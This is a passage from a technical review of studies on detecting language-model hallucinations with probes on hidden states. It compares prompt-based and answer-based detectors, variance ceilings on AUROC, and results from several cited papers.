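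Akarlar acknowledges that the margins of error are wide, that there was no statistical correction for trying 28 layers, and that the experiment used only one small model. Akarlar also acknowledges that the method measures the consequences of the first split, not its cause. The experiment is best treated as a reason to run a larger one.

### When the right answer is available but loses

If the choice between answers happens during generation, the right one should often still be in the running when the model picks the wrong one. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, measured how often this is the case. They look at the commitment step and add up the probabilities of all the tokens that could start a correct answer:

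$$P_{\text{mass}}(t;c^*) = \sum_{v \in S_{c^*}} P(v \mid Q, y_{<t})$$

Here $c^*$ is the correct answer as a concept, however it is worded, and $S_{c^*}$ is the set of first tokens of its accepted names. $Q$ is the question, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens already written. The formula requires the correct answer as input, so it can be used to analyze hallucinations but not to detect them.

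In one of their examples, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. At the commitment step, the model gave a probability of 0.244 to "Saint", 0.131 to "C" and 0.115 to "St", all of which can start an accepted name. The total for the correct concept was 0.501. But the most probable single token was "Mos" at 0.312, presumably the start of "Moscow", so greedy decoding chose it and the model named something else. If the model had sampled from these probabilities, it would have started with an accepted name about half the time.

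Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if the correct concept had a probability of at least 0.2 at the commitment step. They gave nine instruction-tuned models 3,000 short questions each, from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and used greedy decoding. The last column of the table counts only the failures in which the model's first token did not fit any correct name.

| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures, share of errors | First token already wrong, share of errors |
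|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2,671 | 17% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2,262 | 26% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,054 | 28% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% |

The share of commitment failures rises with model size, from 16% to 47%. This is partly because larger models make fewer errors of other kinds, but the number of commitment failures also grows, from 401 to 780 in the Llama models. The trend holds when Yeom and colleagues vary the threshold from 0.1 to 0.4.

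The 47% is easy to overinterpret. In about four fifths of commitment failures, the first token fits a correct name and the answer goes wrong afterwards, as when a model writes "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The measure counts the probability of "Adam" towards "Adam Smith", although it may belong to "Adam Levine", and Yeom and colleagues accept that it cannot separate the two. Some of these answers may not be errors. One of their examples is "George Washington Carver" where the reference is "George Washington", but the substring matching they describe would accept that answer. It is therefore unclear what this group contains, and the firmest evidence is the 2.9% to 10.2% in the last column.

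Even in those cases, split spellings like those of Saint Basil's are mostly a problem in small models and base models (which have had no instruction tuning). Yeom and colleagues compared 128 such failures in Qwen3.5-9B with 840 right answers whose correct concept also had a probability of at least 0.2. The most probable correct token had an average probability of 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the right answers. Their appendix shows that the total probability of the correct concept differed almost as much, at about 0.26 and 0.79, although they first describe the failures as having the same total spread across more tokens.

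A decoding rule that adds up the probabilities of each concept's different spellings and picks the most probable concept fixed only 2.4% of these failures in Llama-3.1-70B and 1.8% in Qwen2.5-72B. So when a large model makes this kind of error, it usually gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, even though the right one also has substantial probability.

Instruction tuning seems to make models more confident in these errors. Among the failures with a wrong first token, the average probability of that token rises from 0.31 in the smallest tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, while in base models it mostly stays near 0.30. This is a problem for any detector that relies on low token probabilities, whether it uses the first answer token or later ones.

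Longer answers are a better test of when the decision happens, because the commitment step, where the answer itself begins, comes later. Yeom and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for complete sentences and aligned 500 responses at that step. Two or more steps earlier, the probability of the correct concept separated right responses from wrong ones no better than chance. Its AUROC peaked at the commitment step and fell back to chance within a few steps. Taken at face value, this strongly supports the view that hallucination is decided during generation, since the useful information seems to appear only when the model names its answer.

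But the measure tracks only the probability that the correct answer comes next. In "The capital of France is Paris", the probability that "Paris" directly follows "The" is close to zero, even if the model can answer the question correctly. The peak therefore shows where in the sentence the answer appears. The hidden states could contain the answer several tokens earlier, or at the end of the prompt, and this measure would not detect it.

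The commitment step would also be less useful to a real detector than the peak suggests. The probability of the generated token had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.62 at every step around the commitment step, with no peak. Token entropy is a poor way to locate the commitment step, since it was highest there in only 20% of responses.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* also reports contradictory results for long answers. The main text gives the correct concept an average probability of 0.77 at the commitment step of wrong responses. An appendix describes that probability as close to zero at every step of wrong responses and concludes that the model did not know the answer. The 0.77 figure instead supports the view that the model knew the correct answer but gave another.

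For short answers, the same work supports both views equally. An instruction-tuned model usually starts a short answer with the answer itself, so the commitment step is the first token. In the Saint Basil's example, the 0.501 and the 0.312 therefore both existed at the end of prefill, and greedy decoding only chose the most probable token. The failure happens at a generation step, but everything that decides it is already in the prompt representation, and a probe can detect part of it there, as Yeom and colleagues also found. Generation matters more when the first token fits a correct name but a later one does not.

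Frontier models also fail to produce facts that they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as stored if the model can supply it when given the original passage up to that point. It counts the fact as recalled only if the model can also answer four questions about it, two of which reverse the fact. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without a reasoning stage they could not recall 25–33%. This standard is strict, since a model that misses any one of the four questions is counted as failing to recall the fact.

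When the models could reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. This supports the second view, because the reasoning comes after prefill, so the prompt alone had not made those facts unreachable. Other results in the study favour the first view, because recall failed much more often for rare facts and reversed questions, and a detector could learn to recognize both from the prompt.

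### Evidence from the question and evidence from the answer

If the prompt contained all the useful evidence, a detector applied to the finished answer would only pick up the same evidence at a later position. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, tests this by cutting the connection between question and answer. It covers 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four question sets. The researchers trained linear probes on hidden states in or next to the answer, then checked what the probes' predictions depended on.

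One of their examples is the question "What is the capital of South Carolina?", which the model answers with Columbia. The key words are "capital" and "South Carolina". Information moves between tokens only through attention, so the researchers blocked all later tokens from attending to the key words, in every layer up to the one the probe reads. This technique is called attention knockout. If the probe's prediction changed, they called the case question-anchored, because the prediction had depended on information from the question. If it stayed the same, they called the case answer-anchored. Blocking random words in the question had much less effect.

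Sorting the cases this way guarantees some difference between the groups, because the probe's prediction cannot change unless its score does. The researchers therefore ran two further tests. In the first, called token patching, they took questions the model had answered correctly and replaced the key words with those of another question, which made the original answer wrong. For example, "Columbia" might now follow a question about a different state. The probe's prediction flipped much more often in question-anchored cases. In the second test, they removed the question and ran the model on the answer alone. The probe's scores changed a lot in question-anchored cases and hardly at all in answer-anchored ones.

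So a probe can sometimes classify an answer without any information from the question. The experiments do not show what it uses instead. It may rely on names that the model tends to produce when it guesses, or on signs of uncertainty in the wording.

Question-anchored cases involve more popular entities and the model answers them correctly more often, whereas answer-anchored cases more often involve rare entities. This challenges the first view, which implies that a rare entity in the prompt should be the clearest warning. The knockout results suggest that the probe relies on the answer when the entity is rare.

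However, part of the difference in accuracy could come from the sorting rule. Without information from the question, a probe may default to one verdict. If that default is "wrong", the verdict can change only for answers the probe first judged "right". Most of those answers will be right if the probe is reasonably accurate, so the question-anchored group would have higher accuracy whatever the mechanism.

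*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* also does not test a detector that runs before generation. A probe trained on answer tokens uses whatever evidence helps most at that position, and a probe trained on the prompt might still find evidence that the model is likely to hallucinate about the same rare entity. But even question-anchored evidence may be unavailable before generation. It may consist of how well "Columbia" fits "South Carolina", which a detector cannot check until there is an answer.

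*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* found that a probe could tell which group a case belonged to from the ordinary hidden states, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.93 for three of the models. The researchers used this finding to build better detectors. One adjusts how strongly the answer attends to the question. Compared with a standard probe, it raised the AUROC for Llama-3-8B from 0.776 to 0.831 on TriviaQA and from 0.702 to 0.791 on Natural Questions. A standard probe therefore misses some of the evidence in a finished answer, so comparing it with a prompt probe may understate how much a detector can gain by waiting for the answer.

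## The view that the prompt sets the odds and generation settles the outcome

In Akarlar's experiment, the model named the wrong capital much more often for Myanmar than for Kazakhstan, but it got each right in some runs. On the third view, which fits both results, the prompt fixes the probability of an error, and sampling then determines whether one happens in a given run.

This view is almost trivially true for a model that samples its answers. How much the prompt and generation each contribute matters more, because it limits how well any prompt-based detector can do.

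### Risk and outcome

In symbols, the hallucination risk of a prompt $x$ is:

$$p^*(x) = \Pr_{a \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[\,a \text{ is wrong}\,]$$

Here $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ is the model's distribution over answers to $x$, and $a$ is one answer drawn from it. The outcome $Y$ is 1 if that answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. For a given model and sampling settings, the risk therefore depends only on the prompt, while the outcome also depends on which answer is drawn.

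If we pick a prompt at random and sample one answer, the variance of the outcome splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}(p^*) + \mathbb{E}\big[p^*(1-p^*)\big]$$

The first part measures how much the risk differs between prompts. A detector that predicted every prompt's risk exactly would explain all of it. The second part is the average variance of a coin flip that comes up "wrong" with probability $p^*$. More information about the prompt cannot reduce it.

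Suppose a third of prompts have a 0.1 risk of a wrong answer, a third 0.5 and a third 0.9. Half of all answers are then wrong, so the total variance is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The variance of the risks is $(0.16 + 0 + 0.16)/3 = 0.107$, and the variance due to chance during generation is $(0.09 + 0.25 + 0.09)/3 = 0.143$. Even knowing every prompt's exact risk would explain only 43% of the total variance.

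The AUROC looks better than that. With 1,000 prompts of each kind and one answer per prompt, the expected counts are:

| Risk | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 100 |

A perfect prompt detector gives each answer a score equal to its prompt's true risk. If we pair every wrong answer with every right one, the wrong answer has the higher score in 76.0% of pairs and the same score in 19.1%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is about 0.856.

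No detector that reads only the prompt can beat this. Take two prompts with risks $p > p'$. The chance that the riskier one goes wrong and the other goes right is $p(1-p')$, and the chance of the reverse is $p'(1-p)$. The first exceeds the second by $p - p'$, so it always pays to rank the riskier prompt higher. The same reasoning gives the ceiling for any set of prompts:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\max} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|p^*(x) - p^*(x')|}{4\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

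where $x$ and $x'$ are two randomly chosen prompts and $\bar p$ is the average risk. If every prompt has the same risk, the ceiling is 0.5 and only generation matters. If every risk is 0 or 1, the ceiling is 1.0 and the prompt decides everything. Real question sets fall somewhere in between.

An AUROC of 0.85 from a prompt detector could therefore be nearly the best possible score on one question set and well below it on another. Researchers have to sample several answers per prompt to find out which is the case.

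### How much is left to chance

In Akarlar's published counts, exactly half of the 1,220 continuations counted as hallucinations, so the total variance is again 0.25. By a rough calculation, the variance is about 0.14 between prompts and 0.11 within them, after a correction for having only 20 runs per prompt. The ceiling for a prompt detector is then about 0.93, which is slightly optimistic because the risks are estimated from the same runs. Akarlar's prompts are not typical, so the split may be different for ordinary questions.

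Results on ordinary benchmarks are broadly similar. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the same split to measure how much a model's test score depends on the choice of questions and how much on luck in sampling. The accuracies on individual questions roughly follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, in the particular form where exactly half the variance lies between questions. For a model that gets half its answers wrong, this puts the ceiling for prompt detectors at about 0.91. Wang fitted the curve to pooled data from models of similar accuracy, which hides some of the differences between questions for any single model, so the true share of variance between questions may be higher. The fit also suggests that stronger models have more questions that they nearly always get right or nearly always get wrong. If so, the prompt gives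 detectors more information about the outcome as models improve.

Lowering the temperature also moves variance from generation to the prompt. When Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, sampling caused most of the noise at a temperature of 0.8, while the choice of questions caused most of it at 0.2. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

Greedy decoding removes chance from generation. Each prompt has only one answer, so its risk is 0 or 1 and the ceiling for predicting from the prompt is 1.0. If a prompt probe still does worse than a probe that reads the answer, the prompt does contain the information, and the gap reflects how much of it a small probe can extract after limited training. A probe that reads a single hidden state may also miss information in other tokens or layers. Under sampling, chance could explain some or all of the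 same gap.

### Training a probe on the risk

Miftakhova and Zaytsev argue that a prompt probe should not be trained to predict a single right-or-wrong label taken from a greedy answer, because the most probable answer may not represent the rest of the distribution. If a model gives the right answer, "Naypyidaw", a probability of 0.10 and each of 18 wrong cities 0.05, greedy decoding picks Naypyidaw and the label is "right", but 90% of sampled answers would be wrong. The reverse can also happen, much as in the Saint Basil's example, when a wrong answer has the highest probability but the many wordings of the right one have a higher combined probability.

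For a model that samples its answers, the greedy label's error as an estimate of risk is $y^{\text{greedy}} - p^*$. Repeating the greedy run does not reduce this error, because the answer stays the same. If a product uses greedy decoding, however, its detector should predict the greedy label.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev instead sample ten answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and use the share that are wrong as a "soft target":

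$$\hat y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} Z_j, \qquad N = 10$$

where $Z_j$ is 1 if answer $j$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. Eight wrong answers out of ten give a target of 0.8. Each $Z_j$ has an average of $p^*$, so $\hat y$ does too, which makes it an unbiased estimate of the risk.

They also prove that no other unbiased estimate based on the same ten answers has a lower variance. The probability of a particular sequence with $T$ wrong answers is $(p^*)^T(1-p^*)^{N-T}$, which depends only on $T$, so the order of the answers adds no information about the risk. The fraction $T/N$ is also the only function of $T$ that averages to $p^*$ for every possible value of $p^*$. By the Lehmann–Scheffé theorem, a standard result in statistics, it therefore has the minimum variance among unbiased estimates. At a risk of 0.5, its standard deviation is 0.16 with ten answers and 0.5 with one.

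The proof assumes that the answers are independent and the marking is correct. It does not cover biased estimates, which can sometimes be closer to the truth on average, or how well a probe will learn from the target.

The probe learns by minimizing the cross-entropy between its prediction $\hat p$ and the soft target:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\hat y \log \hat p - (1-\hat y)\log(1-\hat p)$$

Because the loss is linear in $\hat y$, noise in the target averages out over many questions, and the expected loss is lowest when $\hat p = p^*$. Estimating the target from a single sampled answer per question would give the same minimum, with more noise. Kadavath and colleagues relied on this to train P(IK) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using unusually large batches to cope with the noise.

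Miftakhova and Zaytsev also adapted the attention probe, an existing design for finished answers, to the prompt. It learns a query vector $q$ that determines how much each prompt token counts:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q^\top h_j)}{\sum_k \exp(q^\top h_k)}, \qquad \hat h = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j, \qquad \hat p = \sigma(w^\top \hat h + b)$$

Here $h_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$ at one layer. If three tokens have products $q^\top h_j$ of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, whereas a plain average would weight each token by a third. This weighting adds few adjustable numbers, since $q$ is only as long as one hidden state.

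They tested the probe on three question sets, with prompts that ask for a short answer from a supplied text. With greedy labels, it beat a linear probe that used plain averages in 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set, by 0.5 to 18 points (hundredths of AUROC). But the linear probe was restricted to the last layer, so it was a fairly weak baseline. Each cell of the next table gives the attention probe's AUROC with greedy labels, then with soft targets.

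| Model | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.654 → 0.692 | 0.628 → 0.663 | 0.544 → 0.625 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.770 → 0.802 | 0.690 → 0.712 | 0.581 → 0.588 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.852 → 0.857 | 0.790 → 0.815 | 0.748 → 0.748 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.739 → 0.770 | 0.729 → 0.741 | 0.601 → 0.655 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.732 → 0.780 | 0.702 → 0.716 | 0.633 → 0.633 |

The average gain is 2.7 points, and the score never falls. Many of the individual gains are within the margin of error for test sets of 1,057 to 1,500 questions, but their consistency makes a real effect likely. The two unchanged scores are odd, since probes trained on different targets should rarely match to four digits. They may be the same run reported twice.

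It is less clear why soft targets help. The experiment replaces one greedy answer with ten sampled ones, which changes both the decoding method and the number of answers. A probe trained on one sampled answer per question would separate the two effects. Miftakhova and Zaytsev varied the number of samples on HotpotQA. Going from three to ten raised the AUROC from 0.575 to 0.591 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.525 to 0.583 for Qwen2.5-7B. But in their main results, Llama's AUROC is 0.655 with the same ten samples, so differences between runs or set-ups seem to be as large as the gains.

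The multiple-choice set MMLU-Pro is a bigger problem, because soft targets lowered the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.744 to 0.570. Miftakhova and Zaytsev attribute this to the single-token answers, but a sampled letter has a risk of being wrong just as a sampled name does, so the theory should still apply. One possible explanation is that the test labels come from greedy answers, whose correctness can differ greatly from the sampled risk when the model often picks other letters at temperature 1. Training may also have failed, since the attention probe for the 3B model scored exactly 0.500 on this set with greedy labels, as it would if it had learned nothing.

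All these scores measure how well the probe separates right answers from wrong ones. None measures how closely the predicted risk matches the observed share of wrong answers, which would be the most direct test of the third view.

### Akarlar's probe of the prompt state

Akarlar did make that comparison, on a small scale. For each of 61 prompts, a linear probe used the last prompt token's hidden state, taken from a single pass over the prompt, to predict the share of 20 continuations that were hallucinated. Akarlar tested the probe on each prompt after training it on the other 60. At layer 15 of 28, the correlation between the predicted and actual shares was 0.776. With randomly shuffled shares, the correlation exceeded 0.357 only 1% of the time.

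This is strong evidence that the prompt state contains information about risk, but the correlation is already 0.621 at the first layer, where the model has done very little processing. Simple cues probably explain much of that early correlation. For example, all four arithmetic prompts end in an equals sign, so the last token alone is enough to recognize them.

Akarlar then grouped the layer-15 states by similarity, without using the hallucination rates, and got five clusters:

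| Cluster (Akarlar's label) | Prompts | Mostly | Average hallucination rate | Divided prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 6 | Facts | 0.07 | 0 |
| Computation | 4 | Arithmetic | 0.09 | 2 |
| Reasoning | 15 | Facts and several-step questions | 0.30 | 4 |
| Saddle | 13 | False premises | 0.46 | 12 |
| Narrative | 23 | Invented entities | 0.83 | 9 |

The clusters account for 55% of the variance in hallucination rates. Akarlar takes this to mean that the prompt selects one of a few regimes and sampling determines the result within it. However, the boundaries between clusters are soft, and five clusters were chosen because that number explained the rates best. With six, the share of variance explained falls to 40%.

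The low rate in the retrieval cluster is also misleading, because Akarlar counts continuations that match neither the right nor the wrong answers as not hallucinated. The cluster probably consists of the six prompts about US presidents, since its average rate matches theirs. Only two of the 120 continuations of those prompts matched the right answer, and most matched neither list. The probe therefore predicts how often a listed wrong answer appears, which can be very different from the error rate.

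The clusters follow the kinds of prompt closely, so Akarlar checked whether the probe could rank prompts of the same kind. The correlation was −0.05 for the 22 invented entities, −0.20 for the 14 false premises and 0.45 for the 14 facts, none of them statistically significant. The probe can therefore rank an invented battle as riskier than a sum, but there is no good evidence that it can rank prompts of the same kind, such as Myanmar above Kazakhstan.

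The test was too small to rule this out. With 14 prompts, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.5 to be significant, and the probe had only about a dozen training examples. Nearly all the invented entities also had high rates, which left little variation to predict. The result for facts, the kind of prompt most like ordinary questions, is most worth repeating with more prompts.

### One question with different evidence

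A larger study, *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026), found that a model's confidence before answering can follow risk as the evidence for a single question changes. The researchers gave models the same problem with different amounts of evidence, such as a patient's history alone or with an X-ray or biopsy. They sampled ten answers to each version and fine-tuned the model to predict the share that were correct (so their $p^*$ is one minus the risk). They measured confidence as the probability that the model chooses "answer" over "seek more information" as the first token of a separate reply, so the model doesn't need to answer the problem first.

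In one case, the correct diagnosis for a newborn with a blocked bowel is Hirschsprung disease. Qwen3.5-9B was right in two of ten samples when given only the history, four when the X-ray was added, and all ten when the biopsy was added as well. Before training, its confidence was at least 0.96 for all three versions of the prompt. After training, it was 0.50, 0.51 and 0.97, which reflects the improvement from the biopsy but not the smaller one from the X-ray.

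Li and colleagues measured this in general by correlating changes in confidence with changes in success after adding evidence to a problem. Across four models and three datasets, the correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.45 before training and from 0.39 to 0.72 afterwards. A problem's fixed difficulty cannot explain these correlations, because the question is the same with and without the added evidence.

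The comparison with Akarlar is loose, because adding a decisive test result changes a prompt far more than replacing one country with another, and fine-tuning a whole model is more powerful than training a small probe. The comparison still shows that a prompt signal can make finer distinctions than those between broad kinds of question.

### Two answers to one question

If generation settles the outcome, something during generation should separate right from wrong answers to the same prompt. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this on synthetic logic puzzles with a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times per token. A probe read the hidden states of the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in runs that had not yet stated an answer. Given one right and one wrong run on the same question, it scored the right one higher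 74% of the time, whereas a detector that used only the prompt could do no better than 50%.

When Kirin compared answers to different questions, the hidden states had no clear advantage. On 1,164 puzzles, the probabilities of the generated tokens plus simple facts about the question predicted errors about as well as the hidden states did. This fits the variance split, since differences between questions are the part of the variance that the prompt can explain.

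The 74% comes from only 73 pairs, so the margin of error is about ten points. The same test was inconclusive on school maths problems and on a second version of the model. A fine-tuned language model that read only the text of the 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so much of the signal may be visible in the wording. The signal was strongest when the wrong run was about to state its answer before the right run did, which suggests that the probe partly detects how soon an answer is coming.

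## Short answers: how large the measured gap is

Kirin compared two answers to the same question, so a detector that reads only the prompt could do no better than guess. Most studies instead compare answers to different questions, usually with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so any advantage of reading the answer comes from evidence that is easier to find there.

Researchers measure the gap by training one probe on hidden states from the prompt and another on hidden states from the answer, then testing both on the same questions. The gap is the answer probe's AUROC minus the prompt probe's. The two probes often differ in more than where their hidden states come from, and the other differences can affect the gap as much as that does.

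### Two early comparisons

Kossen and colleagues compared the two positions in 2024. Measuring semantic entropy requires about ten sampled answers, so they trained a linear probe to predict it from a single hidden state. Training the probe requires no correctness labels. Using it requires generating at most one answer, or only prefill if the probe reads the last prompt token. The probe also worked at that token, but less accurately, as Miftakhova and Zaytsev note.

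Semantic entropy is an unusual target for comparing positions because it is a property of the question. If seven samples name Yangon and three name Naypyidaw, the entropy is the same whichever answer the user sees. Reading the answer may make the entropy easier to estimate, but the prompt already determines its value. Estimates made before the answer are therefore less accurate because the information is harder to extract at that point.

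Orgad and colleagues predicted correctness itself and tried more token positions, including the last prompt token, the last generated token and the exact answer tokens. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exact answer tokens gave the best results. A study that measures the signal in the answer at a different token may therefore understate the gap.

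### The scores side by side

Newer studies allow a more direct comparison. In one of them, *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) tested probes on questions in English, Hindi and Hinglish, the mixture of the two that many people in India type. Singh created the Hinglish artificially by replacing some of the content words in Hindi text with English ones.

Each row of the table averages the published scores over the models in that row.

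| Study | Models | Questions | Prompt / answer position | Prompt AUROC | Answer AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miftakhova and Zaytsev | Five, 2–9B | SQuAD | All prompt tokens / all answer tokens | 0.780 | 0.823 | 0.043 |
| Miftakhova and Zaytsev | Same five | Natural Questions | Same | 0.729 | 0.733 | 0.004 |
| Miftakhova and Zaytsev | Same five | HotpotQA | Same | 0.650 | 0.715 | 0.065 |
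| Miftakhova and Zaytsev | Four, 3–7B | BoolQ (yes or no) | Same | 0.898 | 0.927 | 0.029 |
| Miftakhova and Zaytsev | Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | Same | 0.744 | 0.754 | 0.010 |
| Singh | Three, 7–8B | English | Last prompt token / last answer token | 0.765 | 0.847 | 0.082 |
| Singh | Same three | Hindi | Same | 0.957 | 0.982 | 0.025 |
| Singh | Same three | Hinglish | Same | 0.929 | 0.969 | 0.040 |
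| Yeom and colleagues | Four tuned Qwen3.5 | Multiple choice | Last prompt token / first generated token | 0.746 | 0.751 | 0.005 |
| Yeom and colleagues | Four base Qwen3.5 | Multiple choice | Same | 0.722 | 0.752 | 0.030 |
| Roy and colleagues | Seven, 0.1–7B | TriviaQA | Last prompt token / fourth generated token | 0.612 | 0.601 | −0.011 |

The first three rows use attention probes with soft targets (the share of wrong answers among ten samples). The BoolQ and MMLU-Pro rows use attention probes with one label per question. The remaining rows use linear probes, also with one label per question.

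On average, signals from the answer improve prediction in every row but the last. The gaps are small compared with the differences between question sets, and most of the gaps have a fairly specific explanation.

### Short phrases from a supplied passage

In the first three rows, the prompt contains a passage with the answer in it, so these questions test reading more than recall. The gap varies a lot between models. On SQuAD it runs from 0.005 for Gemma-4-E2B to 0.108 for Qwen2.5-3B. On Natural Questions the prompt probe scores clearly higher for Qwen3.5-9B, 0.815 to 0.773. Without that model, the average gap there would be 0.015 instead of 0.004.

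A prompt probe can win because the answer probe in this study reads only the hidden states of the answer tokens. Those states can draw on the prompt through attention, but a short answer may have only two or three of them, while the prompt probe can choose among hundreds. The gap therefore measures the value of reading the answer instead of the prompt. In Bhatnagar and colleagues' *DRIFT* study, the second probe read the answer as well as the question, and it beat the first probe every time.

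Some of the variation is also noise. The larger test sets have 1,500 questions. Even at that size, with half the questions answered wrongly, the margin of error on a single AUROC is roughly ±0.025, so a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 for one model could easily be chance.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev argue that the gap grows as answers get longer and reasoning gets more complex. HotpotQA has the largest gap, but its answers are also short, so only the second reason can apply there. Neither reason explains why the gap is ten times as large on SQuAD as on Natural Questions, since both datasets ask for a phrase from a passage.

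The HotpotQA figure is also the least reliable of the three. Five of its ten soft-target scores, including three for answer probes, are identical to the greedy-label scores. If Miftakhova and Zaytsev copied those scores over, the row mixes two kinds of label. For Llama-2-7B, the gap of 0.073 would then compare a soft-target prompt probe with a greedy-label answer probe. With greedy labels for both probes, that model's gap is 0.126.

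Singh also supplied the passage, and found a larger gap in English, from 0.042 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.139 for Mistral-7B. The English questions come from XQuAD, which is derived from SQuAD, so the two studies overlap in material. Singh's linear probes have an average gap of 0.082, close to the 0.086 average for Miftakhova and Zaytsev's linear probes on SQuAD. The match is partly luck, since the models differ and the probes read different tokens, but it suggests that the larger gap is due more to the probe than to the questions.

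The Hindi and Hinglish scores are so close to 1.0 that they leave little room for a gap, and they rest on very few right answers. Mistral-7B answered only 17 of 2,242 Hindi questions correctly by Singh's rule, which requires enough word overlap with the reference. With so few right answers, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUROC by 0.059, which is more than the model's measured gap of 0.043. The model was given the passage and still failed more than 99% of the time, so it may also have been answering in the wrong language or format. In that case, the probe is detecting something other than hallucination. Singh acknowledges the imbalance, and the English results are much more reliable.

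### Answers of a single token

A tuned model typically answers a multiple-choice question with one letter. As with the yes-or-no questions about images, a probe on the last prompt token already has access to nearly everything about the answer, so the gap should be close to zero. Yeom and colleagues measured gaps of −0.011, 0.015, 0.021 and −0.005 for the four tuned Qwen3.5 models, using 1,000 questions and the last layer. One would expect differences of this size from noise alone.

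The base models appear to differ, with an average gap of 0.030, but most of it comes from the 2B model (0.080) and the 4B model (0.034). The 0.8B and 9B models gained 0.008 and lost 0.001, respectively. Yeom and colleagues also recorded how each model opens its reply to a short question. The 2B and 4B base models gave a line break more than 90% probability, while the other two were much less consistent. If the models behaved the same way on multiple-choice questions, the "after" reading for the 2B and 4B models came just before the answer. Their gain would then come from one more step of computation rather than from the answer itself.

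Results on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions show that a probe can easily miss a signal at the end of the prompt. Miftakhova and Zaytsev found large gaps, between 0.125 and 0.220, with linear probes. With attention probes, the gap was about 0.001 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.011 for Llama-2-7B and zero for Mistral-7B, but still 0.102 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The linear probe averages the hidden states of the whole prompt, which includes a passage, so the one state that produces "yes" or "no" contributes very little. An attention probe can learn to put most of its weight on that state. (In their main text, Miftakhova and Zaytsev write that attention loses its advantage on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Their own BoolQ scores contradict this, since attention raised the AUROC of the prompt probe by between 0.02 and 0.22.)

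A gap of zero on single-token answers is no guide to what happens when the model has to write a name or a phrase.

### How the choice of probe changes the gap

The BoolQ result is an extreme case of a pattern also found on the main question sets. The next table uses scores from Miftakhova and Zaytsev to compare the average gap for three kinds of probe on the same models and questions.

| Probe and training labels | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
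|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, greedy labels | 0.086 | 0.072 | 0.105 |
| Attention probe, greedy labels | 0.060 | 0.018 | 0.083 |
| Attention probe, soft targets | 0.043 | 0.004 | 0.065 |

Over all 15 combinations of model and question set, the average gap falls from 0.088 with the weakest probe to 0.037 with the strongest. The stronger design helps at both positions, but more at the prompt. On SQuAD, it raises average AUROC by 0.151 for the prompt probe and 0.108 for the answer probe. This makes sense if the evidence in a long prompt sits in a few tokens that the probe has to find.

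A study that uses only linear probes will tend to report a large gap, which could lead readers to wrongly conclude that the information was missing before the answer. A comparison can also make the gap look too small if the prompt probe has better labels. Miftakhova and Zaytsev report, based on a test of average ranks, that their prompt probe with soft targets performs comparably to an answer probe with greedy labels. The average gap between these two probes is 0.027, and it rises to 0.037 when both get soft targets.

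The same problem affects the most striking result in favour of the prompt. Mrykhin and Malykh add a few trainable vectors to the model's input, usually in front of the prompt, as if they were extra tokens. The model's own weights stay fixed, and training adjusts the vectors so that the hidden state the probe reads separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly. With five vectors of 4,096 numbers each, the detector has 24,577 trainable parameters, compared with 4,097 for a plain linear probe.

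They tested three sizes of Qwen3 on trivia, school maths and medical exam questions. Their detector, reading only the prompt, beat a plain linear probe that read the finished answer in eight of the nine combinations. (The maths prompts ask for written-out reasoning, so those three combinations are not really short answers.)

This shows that a signal from the prompt can be at least as good as one from the answer. But the detector used on the prompt was the stronger one, so the result doesn't show that the prompt is as informative as the answer. When both detectors were applied to the finished answer, the learned vectors raised the AUROC by 0.005 to 0.113, and by 0.064 on average.

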